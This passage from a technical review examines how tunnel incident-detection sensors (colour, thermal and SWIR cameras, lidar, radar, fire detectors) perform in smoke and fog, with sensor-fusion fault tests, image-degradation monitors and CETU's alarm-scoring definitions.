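On 15 November 2021, Ladstaedter and colleagues burned car tyres in a railway tunnel at Zentrum am Berg, a test centre at the Erzberg in Austria. They placed a colour camera, a thermal camera, a laser scanner and a radar side by side, about 5 metres behind the fire. Fans blew the smoke away from the sensors at up to 2 metres per second, towards ten upright plates 15 to 66 metres from the sensors. Each plate had black-and-white squares for the colour camera, with a lamp on the lower one. Every second plate also had a small metal disc, heated to about 40 °C, for the thermal camera.

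The team counted a target as visible to a camera if its contrast was at least 5 on a scale of 255 brightness levels, and a plate as visible to the scanner if it filled at least half of its usual area in the scan. They did not run an object detector, so the results describe only the sensor data a detector would have to work with.

| Sensor | Thickest smoke | Main cause of losses |
|---|---|---|
| Colour camera | No plates visible in the first run, at least one in the second | Smoke removed the contrast |
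| Laser scanner | Much the same as the colour camera | Smoke weakened the pulses on the way out and back |
| Thermal camera | All five discs visible most of the time | Flames, very hot smoke or firefighters in the line of sight |
| Radar | No recording | Not applicable |

In the first run, the scanner lost the farthest plate about four minutes after ignition and the nearest one three minutes later. The five plates between 43 and 21 metres disappeared within 39 seconds. A system that checked its picture quality once a minute could have missed the whole loss as it happened.

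The scanner's range was about 5 metres longer than the colour camera's in the first run but slightly shorter for a time in the second, when the smoke thickened faster. Two runs with opposite results do not establish an advantage for either sensor. Simple optics also predicts a small difference. If absorption by soot is inversely proportional to wavelength, K at the scanner's 1.5 micrometres is about 37% of its value for green light. The laser crosses the smoke twice, so its total loss is about 73% of the loss for visible light.

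Ladstaedter and colleagues did not publish an extinction coefficient, but their contrast values allow a rough estimate. At one moment in the second run, the three nearest plates, at 15.3, 20.6 and 26.2 metres, had contrasts of 19.3, 8.1 and 4.8. If all three had the same contrast in clear air, then:

K = ln(19.3 / 4.8) / (26.2 − 15.3) ≈ 0.13 per metre

By the 3/K rule, this corresponds to a visibility of about 23 metres. But the smoke was uneven, and the same calculation gives a K of 0.16 between the first two plates and 0.09 between the next two. The team counted the third plate as visible although its contrast of 4.8 was just below their own limit of 5.

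At that moment all five heated discs were still well above the limit, including the one 60 metres away. The thermal camera's lead is more convincing because the discs were near the tops of the plates, where the smoke was thicker, while the colour camera's results come from the lower squares. Firefighters also walked among the plates, and the thermal camera could follow them over the full 70 metres.

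Other parts of the set-up favoured the thermal camera. Its field of view was only 15 degrees wide, so the smoke had cooled considerably before it entered the picture. A tunnel camera that covers the whole road could have the fire in view. The team also converted the thermal images to a brightness scale that ended well below 40 °C, so a disc could lose some of its signal without looking any darker. The plates were almost invisible at first because they were as warm as the tunnel, and appeared only after the fire heated them.

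The radar results are promising but incomplete. The radar's settings limited it to 40 metres, which covered five of the ten plates, and it detected all five in every recording. At one point in the second run, it showed two firefighters walking at 26 and 36 metres who were practically invisible in the colour picture. But the operators had to start and stop each recording by hand, which they could not do in the heaviest smoke, so there are no radar data from the peak of either run. The firefighters were also moving, and radar picks out a moving person more easily than one who has collapsed.

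### Short-wave infrared cameras in a fog chamber

A fog chamber allows much closer control than a tyre fire. Cerema, a French public research centre, runs a platform that produces fog and rain and measures visibility and rainfall. Mehra, Riffard and colleagues used it to compare an ordinary camera with two short-wave infrared (SWIR) cameras in *Would SWIR modality help for detection and segmentation in harsh weather conditions* (2025). The Xenics camera had a conventional infrared sensor, and the SVS camera had a newer type based on quantum dots.

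The scene contained one person and one parked car, and neither moved. In the fog sequence, visibility fell from around a kilometre to roughly 10 metres and then recovered, while each camera took a picture every five seconds. The team ran several detectors trained on ordinary photographs, including YOLOv8 with a confidence threshold of 0.25. They also stretched the contrast of the SWIR images before detection. The table gives YOLOv8's recall:

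| Camera | Rain, original | Rain, stretched | Fog, original | Fog, stretched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visible light | 100% | Not tested | 59.2% | Not tested |
| SVS | 90.0% | 97.6% | 57.5% | 58.0% |
| Xenics | 61.2% | 76.8% | 44.8% | 63.2% |

The table gives only weak support for Mehra and colleagues' conclusion that SWIR improves detection in harsh weather. On the original images, the visible-light camera had the highest recall in both rain and fog. The Xenics camera overtook it in fog only after contrast stretching, and then by only 110 detections to 103, out of a possible 174. The visible-light images were not stretched. Fog mainly removes contrast, so stretching might have improved detection in those images too.

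Grounded SAM, a second detector that searches for objects named in a text prompt, made 120 detections in fog with the SVS camera, compared with 99 with the visible-light camera. But it also made 111 false detections with the SVS camera, compared with 4 with the visible-light camera. In a tunnel, that many false detections could cancel out the benefit of the extra ones.

The curves over time show that both SWIR cameras kept working for longer as the fog thickened, and they are better evidence for SWIR than the recall figures. This difference is hard to see in the recall figures because they average over the whole sequence, including the parts with good visibility. Since the platform measured visibility continuously, a table of recall at visibilities of 50, 30 and 20 metres would have been more useful to someone choosing a camera.

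The rain sequence shows why visibility needs its own measurement. Partway through, the platform switched to fewer, larger drops. The view became clearer and the results improved, even though the rainfall rate kept rising. If only the rainfall rate had been reported, the cameras would have seemed to perform better in heavier rain.

The chamber can reproduce the same fog, but the team ran each type of weather only once. The 87 fog images show the same person and car in the same places, so they are closer to one test with two objects than to 87 independent tests.

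### Infrared cameras on Californian roads

The California Department of Transportation wanted to know whether thermal cameras could help its snowplow and tow truck drivers. A team at the University of California, Davis mounted a colour camera and two thermal cameras, a FLIR and an InfiRay Xsafe-II, on the roof of a car. They drove more than 1,000 miles, about 200 of them in severe weather, and collected most of the fog footage around San Francisco and Pacifica.

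Naddaf-Sh, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Infrared Vision Systems for Emergency Vehicle Driver Assistance in Low-Visibility Conditions*, report the results at a fixed confidence threshold of 0.7. The precision values below follow from the paper's recall and F1 scores:

| Condition | Recall, colour | Recall, FLIR | Recall, Xsafe-II | Precision, colour | Precision, FLIR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear day | 81% | 89% | 79% | 86% | 100% |
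| Late afternoon | 77% | 92% | 80% | 70% | 97% |
| Clear night | 70% | 89% | 80% | 71% | 97% |
| Foggy day | 53% | 70% | 59% | 86% | 96% |
| Foggy night | 37% | 83% | 63% | 67% | 97% |

At night, fog nearly halved the colour camera's recall but lowered the FLIR's by only about 6 points. The colour camera also lost some recall in the late afternoon, when the sun was low, while the FLIR did not.

The paper's mAP scores for the colour camera are probably a mistake. In all five conditions, they match the camera's precision in the table to within about 0.0002, so its mAP column seems to contain precision instead. In daytime fog, the colour camera's listed score is 0.858, against 0.711 for the FLIR. If the 0.858 is precision, most of the boxes the detector drew in fog were correct, although it missed nearly half of the objects, and the score is not comparable with the thermal cameras' mAP.

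The raw counts in the project's final report, *Evaluation of Commercial Forward-Looking Infrared Driver Assistance Technology* (Naddaf Shargh, Lee and colleagues, 2025), show a problem with the recall figures. People labelled each camera's images separately and could label only what they saw in them. For the foggy nights, they labelled 3,131 vehicles in the FLIR images but only 2,059 in the same number of colour images. The colour system reported 665 vehicles, or 32% of those labelled in the colour images but only 21% of those labelled in the FLIR images.

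In daytime fog, the same problem made the FLIR look better than it was. People could see 1,060 vehicles in the colour images but only 872 in the FLIR images, though differences in the cameras' fields of view may explain part of the gap. Shared labels, like those of M3FD, would have avoided the problem.

The pedestrian counts are more worrying. In daytime fog, the colour system found 3 of 83 pedestrians, the FLIR 34 of 82 and the Xsafe-II 43 of 82. These misses have little effect on overall recall because there were about ten times as many vehicles. The detection counts may be slightly too high because the report does not separate correct from false detections. On the foggy nights, for example, the colour system reported six cyclists where the labels contained none.

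The two publications also differ on how well the colour camera did on clear nights. Both used 1,000 frames per camera, but the final report's counts give the colour system a recall of 31% for vehicles, while the paper gives 70% for all objects. Naddaf-Sh and colleagues had further trained their colour detector on part of their own footage, which probably explains much of the difference. If the test frames came from the same drives as the training footage, near-identical images may have inflated the paper's figure. Even so, the colour camera did much worse than the FLIR on foggy nights.

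The team did not publish the visibility on any of the drives. The FLIR's recall was 13 points higher on foggy nights than on foggy days, although a thermal camera needs no light. The fog may have been thinner on those nights, or the traffic different. For the same reason, the colour camera's drop from 53% to 37% cannot be attributed to darkness alone. In some daytime footage, water drops on the lens seemed to do more harm than the fog, which matters for any camera behind an exposed window.

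In a separate test, Naddaf Shargh and colleagues used a fog machine in a tent measuring about 3 by 6 metres. The colour camera showed nothing usable in dense fog, but both thermal cameras showed people and objects clearly. The researchers recorded the fog's density but did not publish it, and a test over 6 metres is weak evidence of how the cameras would perform in a tunnel. If the artificial fog had a K of 0.05 for a thermal camera, 74% of the contrast would remain at 6 metres but only 5% at 60. Fog machines also tend to make finer droplets than those in natural fog, which gives longer wavelengths an advantage.

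Eight drivers who used a thermal camera at work rated it 3.6 out of 5 for usefulness in fog, but 2.75 for improving safety. One gave it the lowest mark in every category and called it a distraction. The report's summary says the field tests showed reliable detection in heavy snowfall, but the detection tables contain no results for snow.

### Full-scale tests of tunnel fire detectors

The targets in these experiments were fire and smoke. The largest independent programme, a Canadian-led project, ran full-scale fires in a laboratory tunnel in Ottawa and in the Carré-Viger road tunnel in Montreal. It was planned to run from November 2005 to November 2007 (National Research Council Canada, 2006), so the detectors predate today's neural networks. The project tested nine systems, including three video systems, heat-sensing cables along the ceiling and an infrared flame detector.

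The laboratory tunnel was 37.5 metres long, 10 metres wide and 5.5 metres high. Most of the fires were pools of burning petrol, from 125 kilowatts to 3.4 megawatts. Some burned in the open, and others under a mock-up of a car or behind a large vehicle. The team also simulated fires in engine and passenger compartments and pulled a small burning source through the tunnel to imitate a moving vehicle. The air was still or moved at 1.5 or 3 metres per second.

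The cameras had the most difficulty with fires shielded by vehicles. In Montreal, all three video systems detected a small open fire of about 125 kilowatts from 60 metres, the limit of their range. When a fire of about 625 kilowatts burned behind a vehicle at the same distance, with an air speed of 1.3 metres per second, only one system detected it. In the laboratory, one video system failed to detect any fire behind the large vehicle because the flames were out of its view. None of the video systems detected the small moving fire.

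Wind usually delayed the heat cables by cooling the air at the ceiling, but they responded sooner to a large fire under a vehicle because the wind made it burn harder. The video systems generally took longer to detect fires behind a vehicle as the air speed rose. The wind broke up the smoke layer and spread smoke over the full height of the tunnel, between the fire and the cameras. In still air, the smoke stayed near the ceiling and the air at head height remained much clearer, so a camera test in still air can overstate how well an operator will see once the fans are running.

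The time to alarm depends heavily on the type of fire. *Tunnel Fire Detection and Warning Systems*, an appendix to a US National Academies report, reports that in recent tests heat cables detected both open and shielded fires within 90 seconds and infrared flame detectors within 60. Newer video systems can be faster. In *Development and Application of Fire Video Image Detection Technology*, Dai, Jiang and colleagues (2019) report that one such system detected a 0.4-square-metre petrol fire from 125 metres away in 31 seconds, in a wind of 5.5 metres per second.

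That is a much longer range than in the Canadian tests, but it is one result from a programme of more than 100 fires in Chinese tunnels, and the review does not give the spread of times or the number of missed fires. Two of the review's four authors worked for fire-technology companies. A time of 31 seconds from the ignition of a petrol pool is also close to a best case, because petrol reaches full heat almost at once, whereas a burning car typically takes 8 to 12 minutes. In the Canadian tests, all the systems were slow to respond to fires inside vehicles because there was little flame, heat or smoke in the first few minutes.

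Detecting fires quickly is of little use if the same settings produce false alarms every day. The Canadian project tested this well by running detectors in New York's Lincoln Tunnel for a year with the same alarm settings as in the fire tests. According to Dai and colleagues, the video systems produced many false alarms, caused by flashing lights on service vehicles, dirty camera windows and sunlight reflected into the entrance. *Tunnel Fire Detection and Warning Systems* reports no false alarms over a year for the latest infrared flame detectors. Dai and colleagues also report that an earlier European trial of three video systems had tens of false alarms in less than a week.

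Stricter alarm rules reduce false alarms but delay the alarm, so an alarm time and a false alarm frequency are meaningful together only if they come from the same settings. In the Chinese tests, dirt on the camera window had little effect on flame detection but made smoke harder to detect. This makes sense because a flame is bright, while thin smoke only slightly changes the contrast of the background. A system that passes a petrol fire test with a dirty window could therefore still miss a smouldering lorry.

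### Pedestrians on a dark test track

On a test track, a car drives towards a dummy crossing the road, and testers record whether the car brakes in time. The test covers everything from the sensor to the brakes, so a late detection counts as a failure if the car hits the dummy. This makes the result much closer to a real outcome than recall per frame.

In January 2025 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research body funded by insurers, published night-time tests of automatic braking in three cars from the 2023 model year. The Honda CR-V and the Mazda CX-5 hit a dummy in more than four out of five runs, but the Subaru Forester hit it only once. This large gap between cars sold at the same time shows that the presence of automatic braking is a poor guide to how well it works at night.

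The testers also tried the dummy in reflective strips, like those on a road worker's jacket. The strips made the Honda and the Mazda less likely to react, although they make a person easier for a driver to see. This may be because the camera records a few bright bars on a dark background, which do not look like the people in the training images. This is a good reason to include reflective clothing in any night test, since road workers and emergency crews are the people most often on foot in live traffic.

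The result may not fully apply to a fixed tunnel camera. Reflective strips send light back towards its source, so they look brightest from close to the headlamps. A camera near the tunnel ceiling receives much less of this light, and the jacket may look like an ordinary one with pale stripes in its images. But a patrol vehicle's camera would have the same problem as the cars on the track, and so might a tunnel camera with its own lamp beside the lens.

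### Hot smoke, cold smoke and repeat runs

Hot smoke is the most realistic test medium, but it is hard to reproduce consistently. The two Austrian fires used the same fuel in the same tunnel on the same day, yet the smoke took about five minutes to build up in the first run and less than one minute in the second. Only trained people with breathing apparatus can walk through hot smoke, and their heavy clothing changes their appearance in both colour and thermal images.

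Cold smoke from a machine is safer and cheaper than a real fire, and tunnel owners can use it in acceptance tests. But it spreads differently because it does not rise like the gases from a fire. Ladstaedter and colleagues rejected it after preliminary trials for this reason and because it is a different substance. The difference is even greater for a thermal camera. Cold smoke cannot cause the glare that briefly blinded the camera in the Austrian tunnel, so a good thermal result in cold smoke is weak evidence of how the camera would perform in a fire.

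Dummies allow many identical runs in conditions too dangerous for people. A dummy at air temperature is nearly invisible to a thermal camera, so it needs heating to realistic skin and clothing temperatures. It should also be able to sit, lie down and crouch, because people in a smoky tunnel do not always walk upright.

The number of runs limits what any of these tests can prove. By the same calculation as for Lee and Shin's four videos, two successes in two runs are compatible with a success rate as low as 22%, and ten successes in ten runs with a rate as low as 74%. Few owners could afford ten large fires for each combination of smoke density, distance and clothing.

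A practical compromise is to do most of the runs in cold smoke and check the results with a few in hot smoke. In both, the tester would measure K along the camera's line of sight, ideally at two heights, and note the value at which the detector first misses a person. Without measuring K, the tester could not tell whether the detector had done worse or the smoke had been thicker. If a detector using an ordinary camera fails at about K = 0.05 in both kinds of smoke, the cold runs are probably a fair guide to its limit. If it fails at 0.05 in cold smoke but at 0.03 in hot smoke, the tester should use the lower value and look for the cause, such as flicker from the flames or a change in the camera's exposure.

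## Tests with several sensors, faulty inputs and simultaneous events

The smoke experiments measured each sensor separately, but in a tunnel with both ordinary and thermal cameras, the detection system has to combine their outputs into one set of alarms. One camera can then detect people the other misses, but the combination can also fail in new ways, for instance when the sensors' clocks are out of sync. A real fire also tends to cause several incidents at once, and most tests stage only one.

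### Combining raw data, features or decisions

A system can combine, or fuse, data from its sensors at different stages. In raw-data fusion, a single network might train on colour images with the thermal image added as a fourth channel. In feature fusion, separate network layers turn each image into arrays of numbers called features, and shared layers use both sets of features to draw the boxes. In decision fusion, each sensor has its own complete detector and alarm rule, and a program merges the alarms.

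The first two methods can combine weak evidence from different sensors. If a person leaves a faint outline in the colour image and a faint warm patch in the thermal one, separate detectors might each give a confidence of 0.4 and miss the person at a threshold of 0.5. A network that uses both images might find the person. However, these methods need images that match in position and time, and a new camera model may require retraining. Decision fusion is easier to test because each sensor has its own alarm log, so testers can see which sensor failed.

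### Independent and shared misses

Suppose a camera and a radar cover the same stretch of road, each misses 10% of incidents, and the system raises an alarm if either sensor does. With independent errors, both miss the same incident in 0.1 × 0.1, or 1%, of cases. If smoke blinds both sensors in the same incidents, the figure is 10%, and the second sensor adds nothing. For cases in between:

P(both miss) = m₁m₂ + ρ √( m₁(1 − m₁) m₂(1 − m₂) )

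Here m₁ and m₂ are the two miss rates, and ρ is the correlation between the misses, which is 0 for independent errors and 1 for identical ones. In the example, the joint miss rate is 0.01 + 0.09ρ, so a correlation of 0.3 raises it from 1% to 3.7%.

Smoke can correlate two sensors' errors even if those errors are independent in clear air. Suppose 5% of incidents occur in smoke that blinds both sensors, and each sensor independently misses 5.3% of the other incidents. Each sensor then misses 10% of all incidents. Both miss the same incident in 5.3% of cases, and about 95% of these shared misses occur in smoke. A tester who measured both sensors only in clear air and multiplied their miss rates would expect shared misses in only 0.3% of cases.

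A stricter rule, which requires both sensors to agree, reduces false alarms but misses more incidents. The table assumes that each sensor alone gives 0.1 false alarms a day:

| Alarm rule | Misses, independent errors | Misses, identical errors | False alarms a day, independent | False alarms a day, identical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One sensor | 10% | 10% | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Either of two | 1% | 10% | 0.2 | 0.1 |
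| Both of two | 19% | 10% | Almost none | 0.1 |

If the two alarms have to come within ten seconds of each other, the system would raise a false alarm by chance about once in 1,200 years. But a maintenance vehicle that falsely triggers both sensors would still cause one. Requiring both alarms is also dangerous in smoke, because once smoke blocks the camera's view, the system ignores every alarm from the radar.

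Requiring detections from two of three sensors is a compromise that misses 2.8% of incidents if the sensors' errors are independent, but it fails if two of them have the same weakness. In the Austrian tyre fires, the laser scanner lost its targets in much the same smoke as the colour camera, so a system with those two and a radar would have failed in thick smoke even if the radar had detected everything.

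To measure how often sensors miss the same incident, a tester has to record all of them during the same incidents, including some in smoke. At least one sensor in a pair would have to detect each of 299 independent incidents to show, with 95% confidence, that the pair misses fewer than 1% of incidents.

### Infrared and thermal images of people in smoke

Truong, Do and Le (2023), in *Real-time Human Detection in Fire Scenarios using Infrared and Thermal Imaging Fusion*, tested feature fusion for use on rescue robots and drones. They released white smoke into a closed room and photographed people posing as victims, using a thermal camera and an infrared camera with its own lamps. They aligned the two cameras using a chessboard warmed by the sun. Its dark squares heat up more than its light ones, so the pattern appears in both images.

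They then modified YOLOv4-Tiny, a small detector, to accept both images and compared it with detectors that used one camera:

| Detector | Input | mAP50 | mAP50-95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv4-Tiny | Infrared | 73.3% | 42.9% |
| YOLOv4-Tiny | Thermal | 88.0% | 68.3% |
| YOLOv5s | Infrared | 79.5% | 63.8% |
| YOLOv5s | Thermal | 91.4% | 77.5% |
| Fused network | Both | 95.9% | 80.2% |

The paper reports an improvement of 3 to 38%, but the 38% is relative to the infrared camera alone. Fusion scored about 4.5 points higher in mAP50 and 2.8 points higher in mAP50-95 than the best thermal detector. Some of this gain may come from other changes to the network.

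The labels may also have made the test too easy. Truong and colleagues drew boxes only on the infrared images and copied them to the thermal ones. If smoke completely hid a person from the infrared camera, that person may have no label, even though the thermal camera matters most in such cases. The 3,000 images, 1,500 from each camera, all show staged scenes. The paper doesn't report how dense the smoke was or whether similar frames were in both the training and test sets.

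The paper's reason for using two cameras is sound. Heavy smoke blocks the infrared camera's view, while a heat source close to a person can disrupt thermal detection even in light smoke. In a tunnel fire, however, both cameras could fail at once if someone is standing next to a burning lorry and behind thick smoke. The paper has no separate results for people near a heat source, or for the fused network with one camera disconnected.

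### Missing, delayed and misaligned data

Researchers on self-driving cars have tested faulty inputs more systematically. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *MSC-Bench*, applied 16 artificial faults, each at three levels, to recordings from nuScenes, whose cars carry six cameras and a lidar. The faults included:

- dropping two, four or five of the cameras, or a third to five sixths of the camera frames
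- removing 8, 16 or 20 of the lidar's beams, or a large share of its echoes
- freezing frames, so that the camera and lidar data no longer came from the same moment
- rotating one sensor relative to the other by 1 to 3 degrees
- adding fog with a visibility of 300, 150 or 50 metres to both sensors
- combining a camera fault with a lidar fault, in six different pairs

They tested six detectors that fuse camera and lidar data. The last column below is the average score under all faults as a share of the clean score:

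| Detector | Clean nuScenes Detection Score | Share kept under faults |
|---|---|---|
| IS-Fusion | 74.0 | 62.1% |
| SparseFusion | 73.2 | 60.1% |
| CMT | 72.9 | 67.2% |
| BEVFusion | 71.4 | 54.9% |
| TransFusion | 70.8 | 60.1% |
| DeepInteraction | 69.1 | 59.0% |

IS-Fusion had the best clean score, but CMT was the most robust to faults. The correlation between the two columns is about 0.46, which is weak evidence of a relationship because there are only six detectors.

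The results for combined faults are the most useful for planning tests. Missing cameras, missing frames and missing lidar echoes had little effect individually, but scores fell substantially when Liu and colleagues combined missing echoes with either camera fault. This would be expected if each sensor had been making up for gaps in the other's data. A system can therefore pass tests of each fault alone and still fail when two minor faults occur together.

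Some faults were harmful on their own. Removing lidar beams lowered the scores considerably even with perfect camera images. Fog and frozen frames had little effect at the first two levels but caused a sharp drop at the third, so a good result at a visibility of 150 metres does not predict performance at 50 metres.

Papers that present new fusion methods report smaller losses. In *DepthFusion* (2025), the average mAP over another set of artificial faults was 63.1%, 6.7 points below the clean score, and weather lowered the score by less than 3 points. *Reliability-Driven LiDAR-Camera Fusion for Robust 3D Object Detection* (2025) reports an mAP of 68.3% without the front camera and 65.9% apparently with only the front camera working. It explains that such methods rely mainly on lidar. If so, the small loss may show that the detector made little use of its cameras, and it would be wrong to expect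 the same resilience when the lidar fails. *SB-BEVFusion* (2026) adds a module to handle missing or corrupted data from either sensor, and reports large gains over existing methods.

These scores do not transfer directly to tunnels, which rarely use this combination of sensors, but the same faults can occur there. If a bump turns a camera by 3 degrees, an object 60 metres away appears about 3 metres to one side, which is most of a lane. A half-second delay between camera and radar shifts the position of a car travelling at 80 km/h by 11 metres but does not affect that of a stopped car, so tests with only stopped cars would not reveal the delay. Four kinds of fault on each of two sensors give eight single-fault tests and 16 tests that combine one fault from each sensor.

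### The Benelux tunnel trial

From May 2020, the contractor Siemens Mobility tested radar, ordinary cameras and thermal cameras alongside the existing induction loops in the Benelux tunnel near Rotterdam. Induction loops are wires in the road surface that detect the metal of passing vehicles. Siemens Mobility ran the trial with the Dutch and Swedish road authorities, partly to prepare for the Stockholm Bypass, a motorway tunnel project for which it supplies incident detection.

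The company also reported the results itself. Stokhof and Wit (2021), in *Automatische incident detectie (AID)*, a set of slides, explain that the team logged every incident from every system and checked it for false alarms and missed detections. It also ran tests at night while the tunnel was closed. These are the findings:

| Sensor | Range | Findings |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary camera | About 120 m | Coped with heavy traffic; sometimes confused fallen loads with stopped vehicles |
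| Radar | About 600 m | Problems with reflections in the tunnel; complicated to calibrate |
| Thermal camera | About 100 m | No advantage in steady light |
| Induction loops | Only vehicles on the loop | Did not detect pedestrians, fallen loads or vehicles stopped between loops |

A radar with five times the range of a camera could reduce the number of devices needed, but one broken radar would leave a much longer gap in coverage. Reflections are a predictable problem in a tunnel because radar waves bounce off the walls and large vehicles, and an indirect echo can look like a vehicle in the wrong place.

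The thermal result applies to steady tunnel lighting, whereas the main advantages of thermal cameras are in smoke, fog, glare and shadows. There are no smoke tests in the slides, so this result does not contradict the strong thermal results from the Austrian tunnel. It gives owners little reason to buy thermal cameras for everyday traffic, but those who want to find people in smoke would need to look at other tests.

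The slides give no detection rates, false alarm counts or number of incidents for any sensor, so readers cannot check how large the differences were. The stated targets are to detect at least 98% of incidents and to keep the share of alarms that are false at 2% or below. The second target is very strict where incidents are rare. A tunnel with 50 cameras and one detected incident a day could have only one false alarm every 49 days, or about 0.0004 per camera per day.

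Since all the sensors recorded the same traffic, the trial's logs should contain the data needed to measure how often two sensors missed the same incident in normal conditions. Stokhof and Wit do not report this rate.

### Several incidents at once

A burning car can produce a stopped-vehicle alarm, a smoke alarm, several pedestrian alarms and a queue of traffic within two minutes, and neighbouring cameras may also report the same events. In the systems CETU describes, the server lists these alarms, and the operator can select one at a time to view.

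If checking an alarm takes 30 seconds and ten arrive together, the operator gets to the last one after four and a half minutes. Smoke alone can keep the alarm list full. If it moves at 2 metres per second past cameras 60 metres apart, it reaches a new camera every 30 seconds, the time it takes to check one alarm. A pedestrian alarm at the end of that list is of little use, even if the detector raised it within two seconds. Testers should therefore record when each alarm appears and when the operator opens it, and check that urgent alarms move to the front of a full list.

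Filters remove repeated alarms from the list. A filter can cover the camera that raised the first alarm, the two cameras on each side of it, and sometimes others nearby. At 60 to 100 metres per camera, those five cameras cover 300 to 500 metres of tunnel. The filter is useful when traffic is queueing and every car that stops would otherwise raise a new alarm, but it can also hide a second breakdown or a collision at the end of the queue. The first incident often causes the second, so the filter is active when another incident is most likely.

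The usual detection rate may not show this problem. CETU gives the example of an owner who chooses to suppress all detections on a camera for two minutes after the first. CETU doesn't count incidents in that period as detectable. If ten of 100 incidents fall in such periods and the system detects the other 90, its detection rate is 100%, although the operator received alarms for only 90% of all incidents. The 100% rate is fair to the supplier, who set up the filter as the owner wished, but the owner needs both figures.

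A filter that distinguishes between types of incident is safer, because a fire or pedestrian alarm can still get through after a stopped-vehicle alarm, but it can hide a second stopped car. Acceptance tests normally check one detection function at a time with the others turned off, so they miss such interactions. In a separate test, with all filters set as in daily use, one car could stop, another could stop 150 metres behind it a minute later, and someone could then get out and walk. If the second car appears in the analyser's log but not on the operator's screen, a filter removed it. If it appears in neither, the detector or its alarm rule missed it.

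Owners can also turn off a type of detection for a camera, a lane or a whole tube during roadworks. If nobody turns it back on, the system will miss every incident of that type there. CETU therefore includes tests of whether the operator can see that a function is off and whether it works again after being turned back on.

Simultaneous events also put more load on the computers. One analyser may serve several cameras, and tracking takes longer when many people and vehicles are in view. If an overloaded analyser drops from 25 frames per second to 10, an alarm rule that waits for 125 frames takes 12.5 seconds instead of five. CETU recommends regular checks of processor load and memory, but a reading from a quiet day is a poor guide to the load during a fire. If a system can replay recorded incidents, a tester could feed them into all of an analyser's inputs at once. The tester could also disconnect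 the analyser during this test to see whether a spare takes over and how long the video goes unanalysed.

### Monitoring the quality of the input

Besides its alarm for poor pictures, an AID system can raise technical alarms when a camera has moved or a video stream is missing. To test these alarms, CETU suggests turning a camera, degrading its picture or interrupting its stream, and checking that the operator gets an alarm.

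Test results depend heavily on how much the tester degrades the picture. A system may notice a completely covered lens but miss a thin film of soot that halves the contrast. Testers should also try both interrupting the stream and freezing it. Freezing is the harder test because a frozen picture of an empty road looks normal and has perfect image quality, even though the detector will never find anything new in it.

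Becker, Weiss and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Aware Object Detection via Degradation Manifolds*, developed a more sensitive monitor. They added a branch to the detector's network that turns each image into a list of numbers, z. During training, they damaged different photographs in the same way and taught the branch to give them similar lists, and to give images with different damage different lists. The result depends mainly on the damage and much less on what the picture shows. The average for clean images, μ, serves as the reference, and the warning score is:

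S = 1 − z · μ

The system warns when S exceeds a threshold that the user sets using clean images. Becker and colleagues evaluated the score by its AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen damaged image gets a higher score than a randomly chosen clean one, which would be 50% for guessing.

| Test images | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Mixed artificial damage, lowest severity | 88.6% |
| Mixed artificial damage, highest severity | 97.1% |
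| Real dense fog, two datasets | 77.4% and 91.0% |
| The same, after training with artificial weather | 81.5% and 97.3% |
| Artificial darkening, four lower severities | 49–51% |
| Artificial darkening, highest severity | 98.1% |

The monitor did much better than the confidence values of the detectors in the comparison, which reached at most 78% even at the highest severity. Confidence is a particularly poor warning signal in a tunnel, because an empty road contains no objects for the detector to score. A plain classifier trained to separate clean from damaged images came closer to the monitor, at 85 to 90%.

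If the detector still works in moderately darkened images, the monitor's failure to flag them may not matter much. Across 24 kinds of damage at five severities, the monitor generally recognised best those that harmed detection most, with a rank correlation of 0.85. The results for contrast are more worrying because, although one contrast filter gave an AUROC of about 99% at every severity, another gave between 48% and 84% with no clear trend. Smoke mainly removes contrast, so the monitor needs testing in real smoke before anyone relies on it in a tunnel.

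When Becker and colleagues set the threshold so that 5% of clean images triggered a warning, the monitor missed 26% of the damaged images at the lowest severity and 9% at the highest. In a tunnel, that 5% rate would produce 108,000 false warnings per camera per day. As with false detections, requiring a warning to last several seconds would not remove errors that persist. A few cameras would probably trigger warnings almost constantly, so each camera would need its own threshold.

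### Testing whether the warning comes in time

Becker and colleagues note that their score is not a calibrated predictor of detection failure, so even with a high AUROC, the warning may not come before the detector starts to miss people. A tester can check this by placing a heated dummy or a parked car in view, gradually increasing the smoke, and recording both the warning and the first lasting failure to detect the object.

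The speed of the smoke matters as well as its density. Suppose the monitor responds at an extinction coefficient K of 0.02 per metre but has to see poor images for ten seconds before it warns, and the detector fails at K = 0.03. If K rises steadily from zero to 0.1, the times are:

| Time for K to reach 0.1 | Warning | Detector fails | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 70 s | 90 s | Warning 20 s early |
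| 1 minute | 22 s | 18 s | Warning 4 s late |

The two Austrian fires differed by about this much, so a monitor could pass a test with slow smoke alone and still warn too late in a fast fire. Testers should count the runs in which the warning came first, because an average lead time can hide late warnings. They should repeat the runs with an empty road to check that the warning does not depend on an object being in view. They also have to count false warnings over many days in clear air at the same settings, since a monitor that always warns would pass every smoke test.

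Other faults need separate test runs. Dirt may build up over weeks, so a warning within an hour is soon enough, but a camera knocked out of position should trigger one within seconds. Smoke can also trigger poor-image alarms on many cameras at once. Listing these with the incident alarms lengthens the operator's queue, but if they go only to the maintenance team, the operator may not know which cameras are obscured.

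In a tunnel with several sensors, the system could respond to the warning automatically. If it normally requires the camera and radar to agree, it could accept alarms from the radar alone once the camera's picture becomes too poor. This would probably cause more false alarms while the smoke lasts, but the obscured camera could no longer block the radar's alarms. To test this, the tester would stage an incident just after the camera fails and check that the radar's alarm reaches the operator.

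## Staged incidents in tunnels before opening

Before an AID system goes into service, the owner can close the tunnel and stage incidents in it. A car stops in front of a camera, someone walks along the road, or a machine fills the tube with smoke, and a tester records whether and when the alarm sounds. This tests the actual cameras, lamps, network and alarm rules, and the tester scores whole incidents instead of individual bounding boxes. The December 2025 guide from CETU sets out a complete programme of such tests and the definitions needed to score them.

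### Alarm classes and indicators

CETU sorts the results into four classes. An alarm is true if someone watching the recording confirms the incident. It is false if that person sees no incident, or sees something the system was not meant to report. A mislabelled alarm gives the wrong type for a real incident, such as "slow vehicle" for a pedestrian. A miss is an incident on the owner's list that raised no alarm.

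With T true alarms, F false alarms and M misses, CETU's *Détection Automatique d'Incidents par analyse d'images en tunnel* (2015), which the new guide replaces, defines two ratios:

Detection rate = T / (T + M)

False alarm share = F / (F + T)

The guide calculates both for each type of incident and for all types together. It adds two more indicators:

False alarm frequency = F / (number of cameras × number of days)

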